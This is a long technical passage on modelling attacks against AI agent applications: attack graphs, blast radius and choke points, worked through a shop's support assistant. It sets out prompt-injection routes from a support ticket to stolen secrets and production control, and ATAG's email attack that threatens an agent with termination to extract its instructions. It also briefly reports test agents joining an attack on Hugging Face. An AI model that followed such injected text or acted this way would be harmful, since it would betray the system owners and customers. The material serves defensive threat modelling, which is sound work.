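An attack graph is a network of the things an attacker can gain, such as a running program, a credential or a role, and the steps that lead from one to the next. It can show how a stored token connects the shop's support container to the production-admin role, a connection that a list of roles misses. Each gain appears only once, however many paths pass through it. Analysts can draw a small graph by hand, or a program can generate one from a description of the system.

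### Where a tree becomes awkward

When the attacker's script reads the shop's secrets store, it gets both the pipeline token and the database password. The token leads to a job in the production network, where the password works. A tree that included the password would have to show the theft below both the token and the password, and repeat the ticket, the injection and the script each time. If an engineer later removed the container's access to the store, the analyst would have to correct every copy. Someone calculating probabilities could also mistake one theft for two independent ones.

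Loops are a worse problem for trees. Suppose the pipeline also builds the software in the support container. An attacker who controlled the pipeline could then take over the container, which gives access to the token and, through it, control of the pipeline. A tree would have to repeat this cycle forever or stop at an arbitrary point, while a graph needs only one extra arrow.

A logical attack graph has separate nodes for facts about the system, the attacker's steps and the attacker's gains. This lets it show, as plain arrows can't, that a step has several conditions, such as needing both the password and access to the production network. A step needs everything that leads into it, like an AND node in an attack tree, while a gain needs only one of the steps that lead into it, like an OR node.

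### How MulVAL derives attack paths

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) presented a program that finds attack paths from facts and rules. A fact might be that a scanner found a certain flaw in the web server, or that the firewall lets internet traffic reach that server. A rule gives a conclusion and the conditions for it. For example, an attacker can run code on a machine if a program there has a flaw that allows remote code execution, the program is listening on the network, and the attacker can reach it. Each conclusion becomes a new fact, which may meet the conditions of another rule. The program continues until no rule produces a new fact.

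Three rules in this style cover most of the shop's route B. The capital letters stand for anything that fits.

1. The attacker runs code in *P* if the attacker influences assistant *A*, and *A* has a tool that runs programs in *P*.
2. The attacker holds credential *C* if the attacker runs code in *P*, programs in *P* can read store *S*, and *S* contains *C*.
3. The attacker runs code in *Q* if the attacker holds *C*, the attacker runs code in *P*, and *C* starts jobs in *Q* when sent from *P*.

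The facts come from the shop's settings. The script tool runs programs in the container, and those programs can read the secrets store, which contains the token and the password. Sending the token from the container starts jobs in the production network. The analyst adds one assumption, that the attacker influences the assistant.

Rule 1 then puts the attacker's code in the container. Rule 2 applies twice and produces both credentials. Rule 3 uses the token to put the attacker's code in the production network. With a similar rule for databases, the program would find that the password now works too. But none of these rules covers looking up a record or replying to a customer, so the program would never find route A.

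Loops in the rules cause no trouble, because the program derives each fact only once. In MulVAL's rules, for example, an attacker who runs code as a user can change that user's files, and one who can change a user's program files can run code as that user.

Ou and colleagues tried the program on part of a real network with about 700 users. The workstations had four known flaws, but only one gave an outsider a way in. The other three required access to the machine, and the administrators trusted everyone who had it. They patched the first flaw, and the rules showed, as a list of flaws could not have, that they could leave the other three unpatched and avoid a restart.

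The method is fast because it assumes that an attacker never loses one capability by gaining another, so the program can ignore the order in which the attacker gains them. The program analysed 2,000 simulated machines in under 16 seconds on a desktop computer of the time.

That assumption is a poor fit for some agent defences. Suppose the shop's software disabled the script tool whenever the assistant had read a customer's ticket. The attacker would gain influence over the model and lose the tool at the same time. Rule 1 would still imply that the attacker could run code, unless the analyst added a condition requiring the tool to remain available after the model has read a stranger's text.

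MulVAL can also add hypothetical flaws and derive their consequences. In a simulated network with 1,000 machines and 20 kinds of program, it tested every possible single flaw in 12 seconds and every pair in 273 seconds. The supposition about the shop's assistant is the same kind of hypothetical, and it lets an analyst proceed without an exact injection rate.

The results depend on what the rules cover. MulVAL could handle 84% of the 202 flaws in the catalogue it used for Red Hat Linux. It left out flaws that only leak or alter data, because the available records did not include which data were affected. Leaks are among the main harms of prompt injection, so a version for AI applications needs other rules.

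### Chains of permissions in company networks

Many intrusions into company networks need few software flaws after the first one, because the intruder can use existing permissions. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) named one such pattern the identity snowball attack. An attacker who controls a computer can act as anyone logged in to it. If one of those people administers other computers, the attacker takes those over too and repeats the process with the people logged in there.

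Their graph has machines, accounts and security groups as its nodes. An arrow from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can control the second. Arrows run from a machine to an account logged in there, from an account to a group it belongs to, and from an account or a group to a machine it administers. Each arrow has only one condition, control of the node it starts from, so following the arrows is enough to find what an attacker could reach.

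Dunagan and colleagues built this graph for one organisation from eight and a half days of records. The graph had about 198,000 machines, 92,000 accounts and 4.5 million arrows. From 981 of 1,000 randomly chosen machines, an attacker could have reached more than 1,000 others. Ten rounds of proposed permission changes would have reduced that number from 981 to 41.

The graph treats every recorded login as if it will happen again, which exaggerates the danger. The researchers therefore also assumed the opposite, that no login recurs and an attacker can use each one only when it happens. The median attacker still reached more than 700 machines within a day. The researchers calculated these results from real settings and logins, but did not confirm them by attacking the network.

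Heat-ray measures how far an attacker could spread. BloodHound, now widely used by security teams, is better known for finding paths to a particular target, usually a Domain Admin account, which has full control of a company's Microsoft directory. A companion program scans the network for accounts, computers, groups and permissions, and BloodHound turns the results into a graph. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) traces the approach to Heat-ray and cites a 2025 finding that about 70% of users in the surveyed networks had at least one path to the most privileged accounts and systems.

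In 2009, Dunagan and colleagues knew of no identity snowball attack inside a large company. SpecterOps (2025), the company behind BloodHound, describes one by intruders known as Storm-0501. They stole one credential after another until they had Domain Admin rights, then got into the victim's cloud accounts through weaknesses in the accounts that synchronised them with the domain.

Ngo points out that these graphs go out of date as people log in and out and administrators change permissions. For the shop, the simple arrows would be a bigger problem, because they can't show that the database password works only from the production network.

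### ATAG's rules for agents

Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, extended MulVAL to applications in which several agents work together. An analyst describes the application with new kinds of fact:

- which agent receives the user's request, and which produces the final answer or action
- which tools each agent has
- which agents pass data to each other, directly or through shared storage
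- which agents exchange data with outside systems
- which model each agent uses, and which safeguards it lacks

Facts about each model's weaknesses come from a database that the researchers created because no standard catalogue existed. Its 44 records cover 37 model versions and come from three papers and the researchers' own attacks. Each record gives the attack, the model version, the tools involved, the kind of harm and, where available, the success rate. In one record, a poisoned document makes a version of Llama 3 leak data 64% of the time.

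This design makes an untested model look safe. If the database has no record for a model, the program finds no attack path through the agent that uses it. Developers change models often, so an analyst would do better to assume that injection succeeds, as MulVAL's tests did with hypothetical flaws.

The researchers tested ATAG on two applications, both using GPT-4o mini. The first plans trips with three agents that run in sequence. One chooses a city, the next researches it and the last writes an itinerary. The attacker adds a sentence to the travel request telling the application to prefer a certain blog. The research agent reads the blog, where hidden text recommends a dangerous location as a restaurant, and the last agent puts it in the itinerary. ATAG's graph has one path with three steps: injection in the first agent, an unsafe visit to an outside site by the second, and misinformation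 from the third. The paper doesn't explain how an attacker would get a sentence into someone else's travel request.

In the second application, an orchestrator assigns work to agents that fetch, categorise, prioritise and answer email. The attacker first sends an email that threatens the categorising agent with termination and asks for its hidden instructions, which the application sends back in a reply. A second email, marked urgent, asks for a search of recent messages with words such as "Confidential" in the subject line. The reply lists each message's subject, sender and first 50 characters. ATAG's graph has six gains, ending with this leak.

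Two of the rules behind the second graph are too strict. One rule requires the hidden instructions to leak before private email can, although an attacker who guessed how the application worked could skip the first email. The other starts every path with an injection into the orchestrator, which receives the owner's request, but the attacker's text arrives later by email. If the owner cleaned only the requests typed to the orchestrator, ATAG would wrongly report that the email attack was impossible.

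ATAG scores the risk of both agents and attack paths. An agent's score is its number of connections multiplied by the success rate of the attacks on its model. On a path, each step's score is the product of the scores of everything the step requires. Each gain's score is the score of its best incoming step multiplied by a weight for that step's rule. The path's risk is the score of its last gain.

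Multiplying scores in this way counts shared conditions repeatedly, even though each appears only once in the graph. In the email rules, the final leak requires the injection directly, again through the wrong categorisation, and twice more through the leak of the instructions. An injection score of 0.5 would contribute a factor of 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. The case studies give no scores, so they don't show whether the ranking of paths is useful.

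The graphs contained every attack that the researchers had carried out, which shows that facts and rules can describe attacks that pass from agent to agent. However, the same researchers wrote the rules and the attacks, and the rules follow the two scenarios closely. The tests don't show whether ATAG would find an attack that the researchers had not thought of, or how many false paths it would report for an unfamiliar application. Gandhi and colleagues leave larger systems to future work.

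### ThreatForest's trees from source code

A person has to write ATAG's facts, which takes time and a good knowledge of the application. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) presents ThreatForest, a system that uses language models to do most of the reading of an application. It takes a source code repository and produces attack trees with suggested defences. All five authors work for AWS.

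The system works in stages:

1. A scanning agent reads the repository and describes the application's services, logins and data flows.
2. A second agent writes threats in a fixed form, giving the attacker, the access they start with, the action and the harm.
3. For each threat, another agent draws an attack tree.
4. A smaller language model matches every step to the ATT&CK technique with the most similar description.
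5. Another agent proposes defences.
6. Ordinary code estimates how likely an attacker is to reach each step and compiles the report.

Ordinary code also checks the agents' output, for example to confirm that each threat names a component from the scan and that the steps in a tree connect properly. If a check fails, the agent tries again, up to a limit. These checks can't detect a false statement if it is well formed.

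People can correct the description of the application, answer an agent's questions about it, and remove, reorder or comment on the threats. All three happen before the trees are generated, so a false step in a tree will reach the report, and someone has to catch it there.

In one example, an insider has permission to read a chatbot's database of past conversations. The tree's eight steps include listing the tables, reading the chat history, extracting personal data and exporting it. The matching model labels the insider's existing permission "Serverless Execution", which describes running code and has little to do with holding a permission.

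Leo and colleagues tested ThreatForest on seven sample applications using Claude Sonnet 4.5. It produced 12 threats and about 240 steps for each. Three language-model raters scored the results from 0 to 1, and a fourth could confirm or lower their scores. The researchers also asked the same model to do the whole job as one agent in a single conversation.

| Measure | ThreatForest | One agent |
|---|---|---|
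| Threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Share of technique labels judged defensible | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Defences | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

ThreatForest's main advantage is the amount of material it produces. For five of the seven applications, its trees also include techniques for all 14 ATT&CK tactics counted in the study, but this is weak evidence of completeness because the raters rejected 71% of the technique labels. The single agent chose labels from its own knowledge, which worked better than matching descriptions. The raters used the same family of models as that agent, so they may have shared some of its mistakes.

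The most common defect in ThreatForest's threats was a reference to a component that the scan had not found, despite the check meant to prevent this. The researchers did not measure how often the system makes things up. It also omits things. For one chatbot, it wrote 12 threats but only nine trees, so at least three threats apparently had no tree.

The scores seem fairly consistent. The first three raters agreed on 90% of the technique labels before the fourth rater's review, and a judge from a different model family was usually within one grade of the panel on the other measures. But the raters and the judge are all models, and they were judging whether a tree looks plausible. The reported numbers do not depend on review by human experts, and nobody tried the attacks.

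ThreatForest also has the problem that attack graphs were meant to solve. It draws its trees separately, so a cloud role that allows both data theft and privilege escalation appears twice. The final report includes overlaps, but the agents don't reason about them while drawing the trees.

### Checking what a program generates

The same facts and rules always give the same graph, so if the shop reran its rules after every permission change, any new path would come from that change. ThreatForest is harder to use this way because a new branch might come from a changed permission or only from random variation in the model's output. Its agents run at a setting that reduces this variation, but Leo and colleagues scored only one run per application, so it isn't clear how much a second run would differ.

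Language models are more useful when a system's description is spread across code, settings and documents. An engineer writing facts for the shop could easily forget that the container can reach the secrets store, and the rules would then produce no path to the token. A model given the whole repository might find that permission, but it would miss one that someone had added directly in the cloud account and never recorded in the code.

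The shop could use a model to propose facts and a rule-based program to derive the paths. An engineer can check a fact such as "programs in the container can read the secrets store" against the live settings in a minute or two. Checking a finished tree takes longer, because ThreatForest's trees average 17 steps and a mistake near the start affects everything that depends on it. If the engineer checked the facts properly, this would keep invented permissions out of the graph, but the program would still miss any path for which nobody had written a rule.

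Neither ATAG nor ThreatForest has been tested in a way that directly measures these errors. In such a test, people who had not seen the rules or prompts would attack a set of working applications and record every path that succeeded. The researchers could then count how many of those paths each program had found, and try the additional paths it reported. The shop could run a small version by putting one harmless fake credential that works in a known place into its secrets store, then checking whether the generated graph includes it.

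## How to define and compute blast radius

A foothold's blast radius is everything an attacker can read, change or stop from that foothold under current permissions. To compute it, an analyst starts at the foothold on an attack graph, which shows how an attacker can get from one gain to the next, and collects everything the attacker can reach from there. The analyst doesn't have to choose a harm first, so the calculation can reveal harms that nobody thought to put at the root of an attack tree.

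### What the term covers

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) defines blast radius as whatever a single mistake or compromise can affect before the system has to authorise something new. An agent's blast radius depends on its credentials, file permissions, network routes and tools, and on any other service that will act on its behalf. Telling the agent in its prompt not to delete anything doesn't change any of these.

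Blast radius depends on the attacker's foothold, so the analyst has to state that foothold. An attacker can't use the shop's pipeline token from a home computer, but can use it to reach production if they also have a program in the support container. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a benchmark for agents on high-performance computers, gives another reason to state the foothold. If an attack assumes administrator access from the start, it shows an ordinary failure of access control, not that text can make an agent act against its owner. The benchmark's footholds include a log the agent will read, a shared cache and another agent that sends it messages.

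Four other quantities are easy to confuse with blast radius:

| Quantity | What it describes | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | The places where an attacker can get in | Adding a chat window would give attackers another way in, but the same reach once inside |
| Likelihood | The chance that an attack succeeds | A more resistant model lowers the chance of an injection, but not what a successful one can reach |
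| Severity | How bad a particular harm is | Leaking 200,000 customer records is worse than leaking 200,000 help articles |
| Damage done | What an attacker actually did | An attacker who could read every record might copy only one |

Reach and damage were far apart at Cline, where someone with the power to publish any code only added OpenClaw.

### Reading, changing and stopping

A single blast-radius number leaves out what the attacker can do with the records. An agent that can read 200,000 records and one that can delete them would both score 200,000, but the shop would have to warn its customers after a leak and restore a backup after a deletion. Jarmak recommends giving agents read-only access by default, but points out that this limits only what they can change, because anything an agent can read may also leak through its output.

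Stopping a service needs its own entry because it may not require permission to change anything. A flood of look-ups could slow the shop's database until customers can't place orders.

Some effects need several permissions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term semantic privilege escalation for a series of tool calls that are each authorised but together exceed what the owner intended. The shop's route A is an example. A list of resources doesn't show such effects, so the analyst also has to list actions and what they achieve together.

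### The algorithm

The calculation has three steps:

1. Write down what the attacker holds at the start.
2. Go through every possible step in the system. If the attacker already meets all of a step's conditions, add what the step gains.
3. Repeat until a complete pass adds nothing.

In symbols, let *H*₀ be the foothold, and let each rule (*C*, *g*) mean that an attacker who has everything in the set *C* can gain *g*. Then

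*H*ₖ₊₁ = *H*ₖ ∪ { *g* : (*C*, *g*) is a rule and *C* ⊆ *H*ₖ }

If an attacker can gain the same thing in two ways, each way gets its own rule. The blast radius is the first *H*ₖ for which *H*ₖ₊₁ = *H*ₖ. Every pass except the last adds at least one gain, so the calculation always ends if the list of possible gains is finite. Like MulVAL's rule-based derivation, the calculation assumes that the attacker keeps every gain, so the order of the rules doesn't affect the result.

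The shop's rules come from its settings. One more resource matters here, the production storage, where the shop keeps customers' uploaded files and its database backups. The production-admin role controls it. Starting from an instruction in a ticket, the calculation runs as follows:

| Pass | New gain | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Influence over the assistant | – |
| 1 | Calls to the look-up, reply and script tools | Influence over the assistant |
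| 2 | Copies of any of the 200,000 customer records | The look-up tool and the reply tool |
| 2 | Code running under the container role | The script tool |
| 3 | The contents of the article store and the secrets store | Code running under the container role |
| 4 | The database password and the pipeline token | The contents of the secrets store |
| 5 | A pipeline job in the production network, under the production-admin role | The token and code running inside the cloud account |
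| 6 | Control of the database | A job in the production network, and either the password or the production-admin role |
| 6 | Control of production storage | A job under the production-admin role |
| 7 | Nothing | – |

Control here means the attacker can read, change and stop the resource. The customer records appear in pass 2 and again, as part of the database, in pass 6, so a defender who closed only one of these routes would leave the records within reach.

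### Removing the pipeline token

Suppose the shop's engineers move the pipeline token somewhere the container cannot read. On the next run, pass 4 produces only the password. The password works only from the production network, which the attacker cannot enter, so pass 5 adds nothing and the calculation stops.

| Resource | With the token | Without the token |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records, through the look-up tool | Read | Read |
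| Article store and secrets store | Read | Read |
| Production database | Read, change, stop | Out of reach |
| Production storage | Read, change, stop | Out of reach |

Moving the token removes the attacker's ability to corrupt or delete the shop's production data, including its backups. It doesn't make the customer records more confidential, since the look-up tool can still read all 200,000. Measuring blast radius only by the number of records an attacker could steal would therefore miss the improvement.

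A simpler program might treat the system as a directed graph and report everything reachable from the script tool. It would follow a path from the script tool to the container, the secrets store, the password and finally the database. Even with the token gone, it would still report that the attacker can change the database, because it treats the password as sufficient and doesn't check the network condition. The engineers might then conclude that moving the token had not protected the database.

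This mistake is hard to notice while the token is in the secrets store, because both methods put the database in the blast radius, one through the pipeline and the other through the password alone. The error appears only when someone uses the program to judge a repair.

### A blast radius with a budget

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, defines blast radius for agents that pass work to one another. A user gives a task to one agent, which may delegate parts of it to others. Each agent *i* has a list of permitted resources *R*ᵢ, a ceiling *β*ᵢ and an amount *c*ᵢ that the session has already used up. Its blast radius is

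BR(*i*) = { *r* ∈ *R*ᵢ : blast(*r*) ≤ *β*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ }

The owner scores every resource from 0 to 1. By default, 40% of the score reflects how many people or systems the resource affects, 40% how hard the harm would be to reverse, and 20% how sensitive the data is. Muruaga's sample scores are 0.72 for a customer record, 0.78 for sending an external email and 0.88 for a production database.

The main theorem about this set is that delegation cannot enlarge it: BR(*i*) ⊆ BR(*i* − 1). When one agent delegates to another, software outside the model restricts the new agent to resources that the old one could also use. The new agent's budget ceiling can't be higher than the old one's, and everything the session has already used counts against it. The new agent therefore has no more resources to choose from and no more budget to use on them.

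The proof assumes that this software always narrows the permissions, keeps a running total of the budget and gives each resource the same score throughout the chain. A real system also needs to send every tool call through one gateway, and the attacker must not be able to compromise that gateway or forge its signatures. The theorem allows the set to stay the same size at every step, so the protection depends on how much the owner narrows it. Muruaga suggests cutting the ceiling to 70% of its previous value at each delegation.

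The shop's assistant has to read a customer record and send a reply, and the sample scores for these actions add up to 0.72 + 0.78 = 1.50. If the shop sets the budget's ceiling at 1.50, an injected ticket can obtain one record instead of 200,000, though the budget doesn't check whose record it is. This limit works only if the shop scores each record separately. If it scored the whole look-up tool as one resource, a call that returned 500 records might use no more of the budget than a call that returned one.

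The ceiling of 1.50 is also higher than the 0.88 for a production database, so only the list of permitted resources keeps the database out of the set. Each session starts with a new budget, so an attacker who sent the shop 20 tickets could collect 20 records. Muruaga found that an attack split across sessions got through, and lists this as a limitation.

The theorem covers authority that agents delegate to each other, not authority that an attacker finds in a secrets store, so it gives no protection on route B. On that route, a program in the shop's container sends its requests straight to the cloud instead of through a gateway for tool calls. The token it steals provides the production-admin role, which the assistant never had and so could not have delegated.

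Muruaga also tested the wider system that includes the budget. He inserted the attacker's tool call into 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, to simulate a model that had already been manipulated. Attempts to send data out succeeded 75–100% of the time without the system and never with it. The success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. In separate runs, the share of legitimate tasks the assistant completed fell by 8.6 percentage points, even with simulated human approval. These results provide little evidence about the budget itself, because Muruaga attributes nearly all the blocking to other rules, which forbid certain combinations of actions and compare each action with the declared task. On another benchmark, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one permitted action still succeeded.

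### A fraction of the system

Roy and Basu (2026), in *MemSentry*, reduce reach to one number. Their system decides whether an agent should save a piece of text to its long-term memory. One of the things it considers is the attack radius, the share of the system's components that the text could affect:

AR = (number of components reached) / (total number of components)

A component counts as reached if any path leads to it. The experiments limited the search to three steps. The test system was a randomly generated graph with 20 components and 28 connections, so its scores don't describe any real company. They ranged from 0.05, for components that affect nothing else, to 0.60.

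The shop has 15 components, if the count includes the assistant, its three tools, the customer records, the container role, the two stores, the password, the token, the pipeline, the production-admin role, the production network, the database and production storage. The table compares three ways of calculating the fraction that an attacker can reach from the assistant:

| Rule for counting a component | With the token | Without the token |
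|---|---|---|
| The attacker meets every condition | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Any path leads to it | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Any path of up to three steps leads to it | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The three-step limit causes the most serious error. The search stops at the secrets store, one step before the token, so it misses the pipeline and everything in production, and the repair appears to have no effect. Roy and Basu use the limit so that the search ends even if the graph contains a loop. A program can instead record which components it has already visited, which ends the search without limiting its depth.

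Even the correct fraction is hard to interpret, because it counts every component equally. It falls from 1.00 to 0.60 when the engineers move the token, and would fall only to 0.53 if they then restricted the look-up tool to the sender's own record. That second change would protect almost all of the 200,000 customers, but it would remove only one of the 15 components from the count. MemSentry weights components by importance in a separate measure of access, but not in the attack radius.

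### Scope and distance

Other researchers use the term for the effect of a single action. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*, a survey of research on agents' permissions, score the risk of an action as

*R* = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)

In the survey, "scope" means the blast radius of an action. Scope is low if the effects stay within one user's session, and high if they could reach global settings, critical infrastructure or systems shared by several customers. The score deliberately excludes likelihood, and a separate measure of trust covers doubts about the agent's inputs and plans.

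Taking the maximum means a harmless-looking scope can't cancel out very sensitive data. It also hides some improvements, because reading customer records in the shop would still score high for confidentiality however much its scope was narrowed. Shi and colleagues refer to earlier work that defines scope as everything a user or program can access in a graph of permissions, but they give no formula for turning that set into a score. In their two worked examples, they simply assign overall risks of 0.9 and 1.0.

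Scoring actions one at a time can also miss what an action leads to. Running a short program in the shop's container has a small scope if the analyst considers only the container, but it matters because the program can read the secrets store and go on from there. To reflect this in the score, the analyst would first have to work out everything the action leads to, which requires the same calculation as before.

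In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) defines "blast radius" differently, as the distance between two actions in a company's hierarchy. Actions in the same department are closer together than actions in different departments, such as finance and engineering, and sensitive data increases the distance. The distance between reading a database and deleting it is zero because both actions concern the same resource. Parisel warns that the measure doesn't capture an operation's severity. His "effective autonomy" is closer to the usual meaning of blast radius, since it includes all the actions of an agent and of every agent it could influence. He intends it as a worst case, not a prediction of what the agents will do.

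These differences matter when a company compares products or reports, because a blast radius of 0.6 could be a share of components, a score for one resource or a distance between departments.

### Shared accounts and self-granted permissions

Suppose the shop's look-up tool and its refund software log in to the database with the same account. An injected instruction can still only make the look-up tool do what its code allows. But an attacker who steals the account's password, and can use it from somewhere the database accepts connections, gets the permissions of both programs. The analyst therefore has to calculate blast radius from everything the account can do, not just what either program normally does with it.

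A shared credential can also make a backup useless. Jarmak discusses one practitioner's account of an agent that deleted a production database and then its backup, using a credential that worked for both. An architecture diagram might have shown them as separate systems, but one mistake could destroy both. The shop has the same weakness because its production-admin role controls both the database and the storage that holds its backups.

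An agent's blast radius includes any access it could gain by changing permissions. Suppose the container's role could not read the secrets store but could edit its own permissions policy. A list of its current permissions would omit access to the secrets, although the attacker could add it with one request. The permission to edit the policy is itself a current permission, so the analyst should write it as a rule and add any access that follows from it.

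The power to grant access is often indirect. Jarmak points out that an agent that can't delete a backup might still be able to take on a backup administrator's role or ask an unrestricted helper program to delete it. Parisel describes an agent that can't read sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. The blast radius includes any access the agent can approve for itself. If a different person has to approve each request, the new access stays outside the blast radius until that person agrees.

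Parisel cites classic work on access control showing that it is generally difficult to decide whether a user could ever acquire a particular right, unless the system restricts how rights can change. The algorithm runs into this difficulty when a role can keep creating new roles, because the list of possible gains may never end. A cautious analyst can treat a role that can grant itself anything as already having every permission in the account, except those blocked by a permission boundary it can't alter.

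### Software on customers' computers

An attacker who can change the software a company sends to customers can also reach those customers' devices, so the company's own permissions don't show the attacker's full reach. The incident at Cline had this form. Suppose the shop's pipeline also builds a mobile app. An attacker with a pipeline job could alter the app, and the altered version would run on customers' phones with whatever access the customers had given the app. None of those phones appears in the shop's cloud account.

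The shop can record how many customers have the app, which permissions the app requests and how quickly updates reach them, though it can't list everything on their phones. It makes sense to keep this separate from the blast radius inside the company, because the shop can shut down its own database connection at once but can't recall an app from phones that have already installed it. Cline's clean release, for example, protected later users but didn't remove the added program from computers that already had it.

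Customers' devices are another reason to extend the calculation beyond the company's network. With the token in the secrets store, an attacker could use a single support ticket to put code on the phone of someone who has never contacted support.

### Time and revocation

Blast radius normally describes what an attacker could do with unlimited time. A defender who responds quickly can limit how much of it the attacker uses. If an attacker copies records at a steady rate, the number copied before the defender cuts off access is

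records copied = min(total records, rate × time)

Suppose the shop's look-up tool returns five records a second. Copying all 200,000 would take about 11 hours, so if the shop stopped an attacker after one hour, the attacker would have 18,000. The blast radius for that hour is still 200,000, because the attacker can choose which records to take first. Stopping the attacker quickly also helps very little against some actions, because reading one password or deleting one database may take less than a second.

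The relevant time runs until the credential stops working, which may be later than the owner thinks. At Cline, developers replacing credentials missed an npm token, which still worked eight days after they began. An analyst who assumed that revocation took minutes would have left out those eight days.

An attacker can keep access gained with a credential even after it is revoked. Suppose the attacker uses the token to start a job in the shop's production network before the engineers revoke it. The job may keep running, and the attacker still has the database password, which works from there. To find the remaining blast radius, the analyst should rerun the algorithm starting from everything the attacker may still hold, leaving out only what the defender has confirmed no longer works. Removing the token before the attack would have kept production out of reach.

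Roy and Basu account for time by multiplying the expected harm of a saved memory by 0.3 if it is temporary, 0.6 if it has a set end date and 1.0 if it never expires. An instruction that lasts longer gives an attacker more chances, but a temporary one could still last long enough to leak a password. Muruaga's gateway is stricter and refuses any action whose permission or approval has expired, but this works only for actions that go through the gateway.

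### Harm without an outside attacker

Blast radius can be calculated without assuming that anyone has bad intentions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's test agents had joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

To cover such cases, the analyst starts from the agent and assumes that it might use any of its tools in any way. In the shop, this gives the same set as an injected ticket, because the first thing the attacker gained in that calculation was influence over the assistant. The agent's permissions are the same in both cases, but the likelihoods differ. An assistant that confuses two customers is unlikely to go on to steal a token and start a pipeline job, whereas an attacker might.

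A method that relies on trust in the source can miss this kind of harm. MemSentry multiplies the predicted harm of saving a dangerous instruction by 1 − *T*, where *T* is the trust in the instruction's source. A verified employee has a trust of 1, so the prediction is zero however many components the instruction could affect. Roy and Basu acknowledge the problem and send risky requests from employees to a person for review.

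### Errors in both directions

The computed set can be too small because it contains only what the rules allow. It omits anything an attacker could reach only through an unknown flaw, such as a way to break out of the shop's container, or through an unrecorded permission. It also omits resources missing from the inventory. For example, an analyst who trusted Amazon's first description of its isolated code interpreter would have missed its remaining connections to the outside.

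The set can also be too large. A role may have permission to read a store that a network rule prevents it from reaching, or a secrets store may contain an expired password. Attack paths that a program finds in source code may also fail in practice. *AgentXploit* (2026) searches agents' code for attack paths, treats them as candidates and then tests them, because access to the code doesn't show that an attack works.

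Both errors can occur in the same calculation, and they don't cancel out. The shop's simple path search wrongly includes the database after the engineers move the token, and it might also miss a flaw in the container.

Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate the blast radius depends on the decision. After a theft, it is usually safer to overestimate, as Google did when it told Drift's customers to treat every connected token as compromised. When a team is choosing between repairs, an overestimate can lead it to reject one that works. It may help to keep one list of what testers have confirmed an attacker can reach and another of what the settings seem to allow. Even the longer list is not an upper limit, because an unknown flaw could add to it.

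Tests can move items between the lists. Jarmak recommends trying a forbidden change with the agent's ordinary identity and checking that the system itself refuses it. The tester should then use the identity with extra permissions to check that the intended action works and that similar destructive actions still fail. The tester has to repeat these tests after any change to a role or tool, because the results apply only to the settings tested.

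An analyst can also change one assumption and rerun the algorithm. If an engineer later opened the shop's database to the rest of the cloud account, the attacker would regain control of the database in pass 5, even without the pipeline token. The shop should therefore also move the password out of the container's reach, even though the current calculation shows no benefit.

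## Choke points and the argument for limiting reach

A blast-radius analysis lists what an attacker could reach, but the shop's engineers still have to decide which steps to block. They could look for a choke point, a step that many attack paths share. More generally, they need a cut, which is a set of steps they can block to close every path to the harm. A step that every path uses is a cut on its own.

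The shop's two paths are {*i*, *a1*, *a2*} and {*i*, *b1*, *b2*, *b3*}. They share only the injection, *i*, which nobody can block reliably. To stop both routes further along, the engineers have to block one step on each, and there are 2 × 3 = 6 ways to choose such a pair. The best choice is probably this one:

1. Restrict the look-up tool to the orders of the customer who sent the ticket, which blocks *a1*.
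2. Remove the container role's permission to read the secrets store, which blocks *b1*.

The engineers could block *a2* instead by having a person approve every reply, but by then the model would already have other customers' records in its input. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) discusses a similar agent that summarises customer cases and drafts responses. Approval limits what the agent sends, but the agent has still read the sensitive data and could disclose it by another permitted route.

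On route B, the pipeline could refuse requests from the container. That would block *b2* but leave the database password within reach, whereas removing the permission protects both secrets.

With both controls in place, an attacker who hijacks the assistant can read the sender's own orders and the help articles, write to the sender, and run programs in a container that holds nothing valuable. The first control also stops an assistant that confuses two customers with similar names from opening the wrong record.

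### Finding the smallest cut

Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002), in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, call a cut a critical set. In their example, an outsider wants full control of a database server and has four kinds of attack step available. The researchers used a program to find every combination of steps that would succeed. The attacker needed three of the four kinds but could succeed without the other, which exploited a flaw in the secure login service. Blocking any one of the three would therefore protect the server. Fixing the login flaw would still leave some attacks possible, but all of them would set off the network's alarm.

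An analyst can easily check a proposed cut by deleting the blocked steps from the graph and seeing whether the attacker can still reach the harm, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Finding the smallest cut is much harder. Six steps give only 64 possible sets to check, but 40 steps give about 1.1 trillion.

Jha and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. It is equivalent to the hitting set problem, which is to find the smallest set that contains at least one member of each set in a collection. Here, each set in the collection contains the steps of one attack. A fairly small graph can contain an enormous number of attacks, and the graphs also grow quickly. When the researchers added two computers and four kinds of attack step to their example, the graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges.

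An analyst can settle for a small cut that may not be the smallest. The greedy method finds one by repeatedly blocking the step that appears in the most remaining attacks, until no attacks are left. If no step appears in more than *k* attacks, this cut has at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* times as many steps as the smallest one. For *k* = 100, that is about 5.2 times as many.

In the shop, the greedy method would choose the injection first, because both routes use it. But no available control can reliably block the injection, so the smallest cut is useless here. The analyst should first rule out any such step. Jha and colleagues allow for this by having the analyst list the available measures and the steps each one removes, but their method still treats every measure as fully effective and equally expensive. Counting how often a technique appears in past attacks doesn't help either, since blocking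 MITRE's "chokepoint techniques" for OpenClaw would still leave one of the four recorded paths open.

### The case for assuming that an injection will succeed

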